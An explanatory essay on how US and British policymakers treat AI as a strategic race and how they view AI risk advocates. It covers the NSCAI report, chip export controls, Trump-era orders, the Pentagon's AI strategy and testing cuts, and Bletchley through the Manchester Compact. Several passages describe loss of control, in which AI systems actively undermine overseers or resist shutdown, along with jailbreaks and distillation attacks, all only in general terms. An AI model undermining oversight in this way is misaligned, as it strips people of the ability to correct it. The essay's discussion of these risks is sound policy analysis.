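# How policymakers see AI as a strategic technology and the people who warn of its risks

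## Who the policymakers are and how their attitudes are measured

Governments see advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of economic and military power that a state should build up at home and keep from its rivals. They also see it as a danger, possibly one that could cause human extinction, and the two views conflict. Politicians heard about the danger mostly from computer scientists, heads of AI companies and campaigners outside government. Their attitudes to AI therefore partly reflect how they see these people, whom they may regard as experts, lobbyists or a sect.

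Policymakers are people who make or shape government decisions as elected legislators, ministers, officials, military officers or political aides. They overlap with security practitioners, who work or once worked in defence, intelligence, diplomacy or related policy. Security practitioners include people who no longer make government decisions, such as retired diplomats.

### What each group decides

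Defence and intelligence officials decide which AI systems to buy, how to test them and what to use them for. In the United States, they can also designate a company a supply-chain risk. This is a government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the use of that supplier in defence work.

Presidents and ministers set the direction of AI policy through orders, export rules and the mandates of government institutes. These mandates emphasize different risks. The Korea AI Safety Institute's mandate includes loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*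 (2026).

Legislators write laws and control spending. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observes that most successful US federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defence bill. This gives members of the defence committees more say over AI than most of their colleagues. Legislators can also require officials to explain their decisions. One law, summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires the Secretary of Defense to tell Congress every year which of a national AI commission's recommendations the department will carry out, and to justify leaving out the rest.

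Aides have no vote, but they draft the bills and decide which visitors and papers reach the member. Local officials also matter more than one would expect. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI guidelines from the city of Seattle influenced Washington state law, and that the states have been filling the gap left by Congress.

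### What it means to call AI strategic

A strategic technology is one that a government believes will affect its power relative to other states. The label brings money and attention from the top, and politicians have often used it loosely. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to pin it down with a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the share of the benefit or harm that firms and individual military services ignore when they act alone, which gives the state a reason to step in. Nationalization is how far those effects favour one country over its rivals. The three factors are multiplied, so a score near zero on any of them makes the overall score low. Basic medical research is useful and firms invest too little in it, but it ranks low because its results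 spread across borders. Many small arms rank low because ordinary markets already supply them.

Ding and Dafoe describe three mechanisms that create such externalities, and they find all of them in AI. The first is that early leads can compound, as when a platform's users supply data that improves its product, which attracts more users. The second is that a technology can lift a whole economy, as railways did, without any single investor capturing enough of the gain to pay for it. The third is that a vital input can come from so few suppliers that an enemy can cut it off, as the British blockade did when it kept Chilean nitrates from German explosives makers in the First World War. Computer chips are the modern equivalent. Ding and Dafoe thought that the economy-wide gains mattered most for AI and that chips were getting too much attention, but the US government gave chips much more attention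 over the next two years.

### The US commission of 2021 and what followed

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which published its final report in March 2021, shows how people close to government saw the strategic argument. A 2018 defence bill created the commission, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce picked its members (The Washington Times, 2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, which included Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle. Both companies sell computing to governments, so some of the people recommending large public spending on AI stood to gain from it.

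In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners started from the convictions that AI would bring "enormous power" to the companies and countries that harnessed it, and that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. They wanted the armed forces ready for AI by 2025, non-defence research funding at $32 billion a year by 2026, and the country at least two generations ahead of China in chips. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that this was urgent because a single plant, 110 miles of water away from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They put the cost of reviving American chipmaking at perhaps $35 billion.

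The commission's executive summary credits AI with large first-mover advantages, but the letter describes it as often open-source and "diffusing rapidly", which would make a lead hard to keep. Ding and Dafoe had already suggested that how long a lead lasts depends on the application. A military can hardly hold a long lead in image recognition, which draws on open civilian research, but it might in complex weapon systems with AI built into them.

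The commissioners saw dangers in AI, and their summary covers adversaries' cyberattacks and disinformation, systems that fail to work as designed, and autonomous weapons that might push a crisis into war. They judged a global ban on such weapons neither feasible nor in the American interest, but asked Washington to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. The summary does not mention human extinction caused by AI. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, which came out 20 months before ChatGPT, described the AI of its day as having "narrow and deep competencies" and left more general systems to future research.

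The chip policy soon went further than they had asked. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. He said the United States must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Biden had just signed the CHIPS Act, with $52 billion for semiconductors. On October 7 the administration barred American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling high-end AI chips to China, a step that CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations".

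### The danger, and the people who warn of it

The arguments about catastrophe concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and what may come after it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Existential Risk* includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have become. Loss of control is a narrower idea, and neither implies the other. People might lose control of AI systems and survive, or destroy themselves with AI that obeyed every instruction.

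Official documents differ on what counts as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and concentrates on AI systems that actively undermine their overseers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases where people passively cede control. The difference matters when asking politicians about loss of control, because one minister may be worried about a machine that resists shutdown and another about a civil service that no longer checks what its software recommends.

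The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three necessary conditions for active loss of control. AI systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, they must tend to use those capabilities that way, and people must deploy them in settings that give them the opportunity. Experts disagree about each condition, so policymakers who consult them get conflicting answers. Some experts think extinction is plausible. Others expect that the capabilities will never arrive, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found such scenarios only weakly plausible but still recommended that governments keep watching for the capabilities that would make them possible.

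AI risk advocates are the people and groups who press governments to act against catastrophic or existential risk from AI. Some work at research institutes and some in campaign groups, though the two often overlap. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, describes its mission as research, field-building and advocacy. Other advocates run or work for the companies that build frontier AI, so some listeners suspect regulatory capture, where firms shape regulation to serve themselves. A few large funders support many of the institutes.

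Much of that money has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. It is a practical project, and its supporters need not accept utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being, though people often confuse the two. The movement's aim leads to concern about AI because extinction would cut off every future generation, so even a small reduction in the chance of it looks well worth funding. Critics reply that this takes attention from harms people can already measure, such as bias and misinformation, and some call the movement a cult.

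VentureBeat reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a funder in the effective altruism movement backed by the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the US government for decades. It had also given $100 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sella Nevo, who ran a centre at RAND with some of this funding, said the links were unsurprising because effective altruists had until recently been among the main groups working on AI safety at all, so anyone who had been in the field for long had probably dealt with them. This explains why people in the field know effective altruists, but not how much the funding shaped the advice.

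Some people also belong to both the strategy and risk communities. RAND's chief executive at the time, Jason Matheny, had been one of the 15 NSCAI commissioners. Another commissioner, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, signed the advocates' best-known warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.

That one-sentence statement, published on May 30, 2023, calls for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities also signed, as did a few people from politics, including US congressman Ted Lieu and Angela Kane, the UN's former high representative for disarmament.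 The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that no leader of Meta signed and that staff confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact.

The organisers kept the sentence short to make it easier to voice such a worry in public, and to let those who shared it see how many others did. As a result, it contains no probability, date or policy, and a signatory could favour a worldwide halt to AI development or no new law at all.

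### Four kinds of evidence about attitudes

Policymakers' attitudes have to be inferred from a combination of confidential surveys, interviews, meetings, public statements, and government actions, each of which can mislead in a different way.

A confidential survey lets officials give opinions they would not express publicly. Researchers can also ask the same questions twice, as Hatz and colleagues did with local US officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT, with just over 500 responses each time. But the results can be biased because officials choose whether to respond. If 30 per cent of officials worry about extinction, and they are twice as likely as the others to fill in a questionnaire on AI, the survey will put the worried share at 46 per cent even if everyone answers honestly. The risk of bias is greater with a convenience sample, which consists of whomever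 the researchers could reach rather than a random draw from the group. A larger sample does not remove the bias.

Interviews and meetings allow follow-up questions, which can reveal why an official holds a view and what would change it. But legislators have reason to agree with campaigners out of politeness when they meet, and the public account of the meeting usually comes from the campaigner. Anonymous sources are also harder to assess. An unnamed US policy expert told VentureBeat that policy people do not tend to think of AI as an area with ideological agendas. That may well be right, but readers cannot tell how many people the expert had in mind, or which ones.

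Anyone can check the wording and date of a public statement. Researchers can also use such statements for public-record scoring, in which they grade politicians' views from what the politicians have published, by hand or with a language model. But politicians speak in public to win over voters, donors and colleagues, so a score measures the position they chose to take. Lieu's 2023 signature is firm evidence that he was willing to link his name to the word "extinction". A colleague's silence is much harder to interpret, because that colleague may reject the idea, may never have encountered it, or may believe it but expect voters to ridicule it.

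Budgets, laws and orders require commitments that make them harder to fake than a speech, but they can reflect mixed motives. Sullivan defended the administration's technology programme as good for jobs, supply chains, scientific discovery and military strength, and a legislator could vote for the CHIPS Act on any one of those grounds. The executive order on AI that Biden issued in October 2023 is even harder to interpret. It required companies to tell the government how they protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system. Politico credited RAND researchers with much of the influence behind the order's requirements. Nevo replied that his centre had no direct part in it, and that the rules on weights repeated commitments the White House had obtained from companies months earlier. Those rules would suit both an official who wanted to keep American models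 out of Chinese hands and one who feared that terrorists might steal a model and build a biological weapon with it.

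## The view that AI is a race to be won

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Over the next 17 months, his administration set out its position in an executive order, a speech by the vice president, an action plan, a Pentagon strategy and a national security memorandum. The officials behind them agree that the United States is in a race for AI and that losing it is more dangerous than moving too fast.

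### The case for speed

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with the fullest statement of the argument. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios (Trump's science and technology adviser), David Sacks (his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio (the national security adviser). They wrote that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". They expected an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, with new drugs, materials and sources of energy. On this view, a country that came second would miss much of this and have to accept the winner's rules.

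The three officials cared about standards because other countries need to buy AI from someone. They argued that if the United States did not meet that demand, its allies would turn to its rivals and come to depend on them. They also wanted American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because businesses and universities around the world might adopt them as the standard.

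Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, applied the argument to the armed forces in his January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense. He expected AI to redefine military affairs within a decade. His strategy also addresses how to keep a lead in a technology that spreads quickly, a question the NSCAI's commissioners had left open. Hegseth's answer was to adopt each new model faster than rivals do, so that a military can stay ahead even if others can obtain a good model within months. A military can also train its systems on its own experience, and Hegseth thought no other military could match the data from two decades of American operations. His under secretary for research, Emil Michael, believes the department has historically used too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military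 Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026).

The officials assume that rivals will not wait. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump complained that while American bureaucracy slowed adoption, competitors kept building military AI and using it "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". On this view, American restraint would make nobody safer, because it would leave the strongest systems with less scrupulous governments. Vice President JD Vance had made a similar point in Paris in February 2025, accusing authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armed forces, spy on people and spread propaganda (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

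The argument against early rules is that nobody yet knows what the industry will become. Vance said that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). In VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, he said the coming industrial revolution depended on innovators who were willing to take risks, and that overregulation would deter them. He also thought strict rules would favour established companies, and he suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. This concern about regulatory capture gives officials a reason to distrust warnings that come from the industry.

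Leading in AI may also make a country somewhat safer. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that the risks in American frontier models were probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". If an American model can write dangerous cyberattacks, the government can study them and prepare before an enemy has the same tool. By the same reasoning, a country that had fallen behind would first learn of the danger when someone else used such a tool.

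### From the executive order to the Action Plan

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The order is less than two pages long and makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan to do this. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. If an agency could not undo a rule immediately, it had to grant every available exemption. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The word "safe" appears only once in the new order, where it cites the title of Biden's. The faults Trump wanted removed from AI systems were "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas".

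Vance explained the policy to foreign governments on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities as making American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers. He said that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future and "hand-wringing about safety" would not (The Washington Times, 2025). He also said this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", as Hodges (2025) noted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. The speech did not bind any agency, but the US delegation acted in keeping with it by not signing a joint statement that more than 60 nations signed (Associated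 Press, 2025).

The Action Plan followed in July. It consists of recommendations to federal agencies, and the law firm McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes its goals as nonbinding. The plan recommends that agencies find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and that they consider a state's AI laws before giving that state federal AI money. It also says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. It recommends exempting many data centres from environmental review and opening federal land for building them.

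They proposed selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software while making it harder for rivals to get the chips. They suggested extending export controls to the component systems inside chipmaking machines, and checking the location of advanced chips to keep smugglers from diverting them. For the military, they recommended a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and agreements giving the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. They also wanted the Pentagon to switch permanently to the AI version of any work it succeeded in automating.

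### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Hegseth signed his strategy on January 9, 2026, as one of three coordinated memoranda, and followed them with a speech on January 12, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told commanders to treat the time it takes to learn and adopt as a decisive variable, and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..."

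AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what its makers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, estimate either risk or say how much misalignment would be too much. His sentence comes just before an order to measure how quickly projects deploy AI, so he may have meant anything from an office assistant that misreads instructions to a weapon that picks the wrong target. He did not say that alignment was unimportant, but a commander who wants to hold a system back because it does not quite do what people want now has to argue against the department's stated policy.

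Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects" to show others how fast the work could go. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. Most of the strategy's other orders came with deadlines, which ran from the date of the memo unless otherwise noted in the table.

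| Who must act | What Hegseth ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Service chiefs and combatant commanders | Name a lead officer for integrating AI | 30 days |
| Military departments, commands and agencies | Choose at least three projects to follow the seven | 30 days |
| Military departments and other components | Hand over current catalogues of their data | 30 days |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | 90 days |
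| Under secretary for acquisition | Put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services | 180 days |
| Leaders of the seven projects | Demonstrate a first version with its users | Six months |
| Chief Digital and AI Office, with suppliers | Deploy the latest models | 30 days after public release |

Commanders also have a financial reason to comply, because the department's cost-assessment director will review the funding of any military exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems. An office that refuses to share data with the Chief Digital and AI Office has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary.

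Suppliers will find the 30-day rule demanding, because Hegseth made it a primary criterion for buying models. Unless the department obtains a model before the public does, the rule leaves a month to test it, approve its security and install it on military networks. The "any lawful use" wording prevents suppliers' own policies from forbidding lawful military uses. This demand led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth also told programme managers to insist on modular designs, so the department can replace one company's component with another's without help from the main contractor.

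### The national security memorandum of June 2026

On June 5, 2026, Trump extended much of this approach to the intelligence agencies and other national security agencies, in a memorandum that replaced one Biden had signed in October 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called the change a decisive shift "from cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The memorandum gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly acquire the most advanced models from several suppliers. Trump wanted to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to people working on national security. He also ordered a training curriculum, shared exchanges of data and models, and a reserve of outside AI experts for the government to call on.

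Under the memorandum, agencies must make sure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and told him to review it every year.

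The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Trump did bar agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, and he made commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. The White House had begun to change its tone on dangerous models by the time he signed the memorandum, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported, but he kept the commitment to rapid adoption.

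### Where safety fits in

These officials care about safety when it means reliability, since an unreliable weapon is of little use. The Action Plan says that the inner workings of frontier AI are "poorly understood", that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, lead a programme to work out why models behave as they do (interpretability), keep them within set limits (control), and make them hold up when someone tries to fool them (adversarial robustness). It also recommends realistic test sites for AI, better methods of measuring what models can do, and meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare results. AI risk advocates ask for much of the same research, but the plan's stated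 reason for it is to let the United States use AI more fully in high-stakes national security work.

Trump went further in June 2026 and ordered agencies, including the Pentagon, to assure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Steerability is close to what researchers mean by alignment, which Hegseth had told the Pentagon in January not to wait for. The president's order prevails on paper, because he told agencies to bring their policies into line with it. But neither document explains what an official should do if a model is 30 days old and its steerability test is not finished.

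The plans for testing are more definite than their funding. The Action Plan has no budget of its own. The 2026 memorandum calls for an AI test range and research on controllability, but both are "subject to the availability of appropriations", so they depend on Congress for money. The memorandum does set a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing AI used in national security, and another for a joint strategy on managing its risks.

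Safety can also mean security against theft and misuse, and officials are readier to impose rules for this purpose. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as an attempt to speed up adoption while hardening systems against foreign theft and manipulation. Trump told agencies to help AI companies vet their staff, protect their data centres and resist distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Action Plan called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with developers to test whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also called for research institutions that take federal money to be required to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the genetic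 sequence and the customer. The government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on promises to comply. Because the plan is devoted largely to removing rules, this requirement suggests that these officials will accept a burden on research when they can picture the criminal or enemy it is meant to stop.

The third view is that safety is an obstacle, and it is strongest in the January 2026 strategy. Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification, along with problems in hiring, contracting and data sharing, among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they hold up experiments and fielding. He told staff to judge risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement not written into law. The Action Plan had asked the Pentagon to keep refining its framework for "Responsible AI". Six months later, Hegseth used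 the same term as the heading for a passage that covers removing diversity policies and suppliers' usage limits but does not mention accidents.

Human extinction appears in none of the four written documents. Their authors worry about failure in combat, and about spies, terrorists and delay.

### The objection from the Pentagon's own testers

Some of the best-informed critics also want the armed forces to have AI quickly, but they complain that Hegseth has weakened the people who test whether it works. In May 2025 he ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The office was to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although it was back up to 45 by September.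 The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

The office's two previous directors replied in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025). (This is Douglas Schmidt, not the Eric Schmidt who chaired the NSCAI.) They gave the example of a drone that cannot connect to a certain network under certain conditions. If testers miss the fault, a whole web of sensors and weapons could fail in battle. They also warned of false confidence, because a polished demonstration or a contractor's glowing report can hide a flaw that only independent trials reveal. Their most awkward argument for Hegseth is that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they do not know. The uncertainty is worse with AI, which can change its behaviour as its data change and give wrong answers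 that sound certain, so some users will distrust working systems and others will trust faulty ones.

Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan found a similar gap in the tests available for language models. In CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, they report that studies proposing or using such tests grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2 per cent concerned defence. Most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity, leaving out most of what a military headquarters does. They counted papers on a public website, so they would have missed any secret testing. Without better tests, they warn, the Pentagon could build a force that "simply makes bad decisions faster". They propose having staff do the same task with and without AI and comparing the results. They also propose judging a model like a junior staff officer, by how well it grasps what the commander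 wants.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, drew the same lesson from experience. He and Philip Reiner wrote the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. They wrote that military algorithms fail "exactly where the data is dirtiest", where testing falls short and when the stakes are highest, and that the government still lacks an independent capacity to test AI systems. They advised the leading AI companies to build up testing inside and outside government instead of putting ever more resources into the race for capability.

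The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since examined the cuts. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the testing office had lost capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more weapons, some outside their expertise, and that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The staff had seen their own office cut, so they were hardly neutral, and the auditors did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed. The list had shrunk from 265 programmes a year earlier because some had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled others. More worryingly, by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. Staff feared that the armed services could use that route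 to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires.

Hegseth replies that caution can also harm people. When he ordered the cuts, he wrote that the office's redundant work was hurting the department's ability to get the best systems to troops rapidly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. In November 2025 he made the point more generally: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he would accept more failed or flawed purchases so that fewer soldiers go into battle without something they need. His view has some support among the practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed. Asked what holds back military AI, they named slow, outdated purchasing in about a quarter of their answers, and in others a culture that "confuses caution with control".

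The strength of this reply depends on when a fault would show up. Hegseth's strategy relies on "continuous field experimentation", in which troops use a system, report problems within days and receive an improved version. That should work well for an office assistant on GenAI.mil, where a bad answer usually just wastes a little time. It will work less well for a drone swarm that fails only under heavy enemy jamming, because its operators may not meet such jamming until a war has started. Schmidt and Guertin would also let front-line units try out new software, if the trials are controlled and the changes can be reversed. Faster delivery reduces the danger to soldiers only if the weapon works, and Hegseth's cuts have left fewer independent testers to check that it does.

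## The view that frontier AI is a danger the state must control

The Pentagon's former testers worried that the armed forces would receive AI that fails in battle. Other officials worry about highly capable models. They consider a model that can find weaknesses in every major operating system a hazard to national security, and they do not think a government can leave decisions about such a model to its builder, even when the builder is a domestic company.

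### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into computers or making a biological weapon. That person may be a paying customer, someone who has tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards (a jailbreak), or a spy who has stolen a copy. Governments can respond by limiting access, testing the safeguards and fixing the software that attackers would target.

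Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, so a government has to find out what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. It may also have to act before a model is released, because a rule about release comes too late if a company loses control of the model during training or testing.

The use of AI to build AI gives officials a reason to worry about hacking and biological abilities, because faster research could bring both sooner, perhaps before anyone had measured them or built safeguards. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, explains that AI companies already have their systems write code, run experiments and repair research software, although people still set the priorities. The more of this work AI does, the more each generation of models shapes the next. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement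 if the work no longer needs people at all. The institute is uncertain how far this will go, and thinks progress could slow down as well as speed up.

### Britain, from Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

Rishi Sunak brought fears about frontier AI into British policy in 2023. On May 24, as prime minister, he met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and his office listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. In a speech on October 26 he called losing control of superintelligence one of the most unlikely and extreme risks, and said people need not lose sleep over it. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest AI developers were warning of such risks.

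At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It covers both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Governments that feared only misuse could also sign it, and it did not require anyone to pass a law. The more practical results were an AI Safety Institute, which Sunak set up to test frontier models, and a voluntary agreement by leading companies to let governments test their models before release.

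Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but its first technology secretary, Peter Kyle, never introduced them. At the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, he renamed Sunak's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would study how people could use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change looked like a concession to Washington, because it came three days after Vance's speech in Paris and dropped subjects that the Trump administration disliked. But the institute kept both of the concerns that had led Sunak to create it, misuse and loss of control. Kyle warned in Munich that losing control of advanced AI, and of AGI in particular, would be catastrophic and that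 governments had to avoid it at all costs.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has gone further than Sunak or Kyle. In a letter dated November 29, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned him that, on its current course, AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. It added that it had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

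Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and he was less guarded than his advisers. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned him, published a transcript online as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In the transcript, the institute calls it "highly uncertain" whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. Burnham then added, apparently in his own words, that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". He also said he did not want to alarm anybody and that AI could do great good in fields such as health research.

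He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about known risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and developers should keep it away from people who would misuse it.

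The measures Burnham can take at home deal mostly with misuse. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promised a law requiring essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and a review of every department's defences. It also cited £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham has only asked AI companies to be transparent and offered to have the institute evaluate their models. The binding rules Labour promised in 2024 are still some way off, because he has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

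### The Gladstone report

In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, the US State Department commissioned a report from Gladstone AI, a small company that briefed officials on the technology. Gladstone's staff spoke to more than 200 people in government, research and the AI companies, and published *Defense in Depth* in March 2024. Their version of the argument was much more drastic. They divided the danger into weaponization and loss of control, and wrote that in the worst case advanced AI could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". They recommended a new federal AI agency and a ban on training models with more than a set amount of computing power, and asked the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights.

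A limit on computing power would apply before a model existed, which makes sense if a model might be dangerous before its release. But it would also stop harmless models, and in 2024 nobody could point to a model that had done anything like the damage Gladstone described. Greg Allen of CSIS told Time magazine that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit, and neither Biden nor Trump did. The report also carried a notice that it did not represent the views of the State Department. Its existence is good evidence that some American officials were asking about catastrophic risk before ChatGPT made the subject popular, but it doesn't show that they agreed with the report's conclusions.

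### Mythos and the change of mind in Washington

The Trump administration became interested in controlling models after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. Politico reported in May that, according to the company, Mythos could find flaws in all the main operating systems and browsers, and tools like it might be widely available within six to 18 months. A company can use such a tool to find and fix flaws in its own network, but an attacker can use it to break in before the company fixes them. Anthropic therefore gave access only to a small group of companies and researchers.

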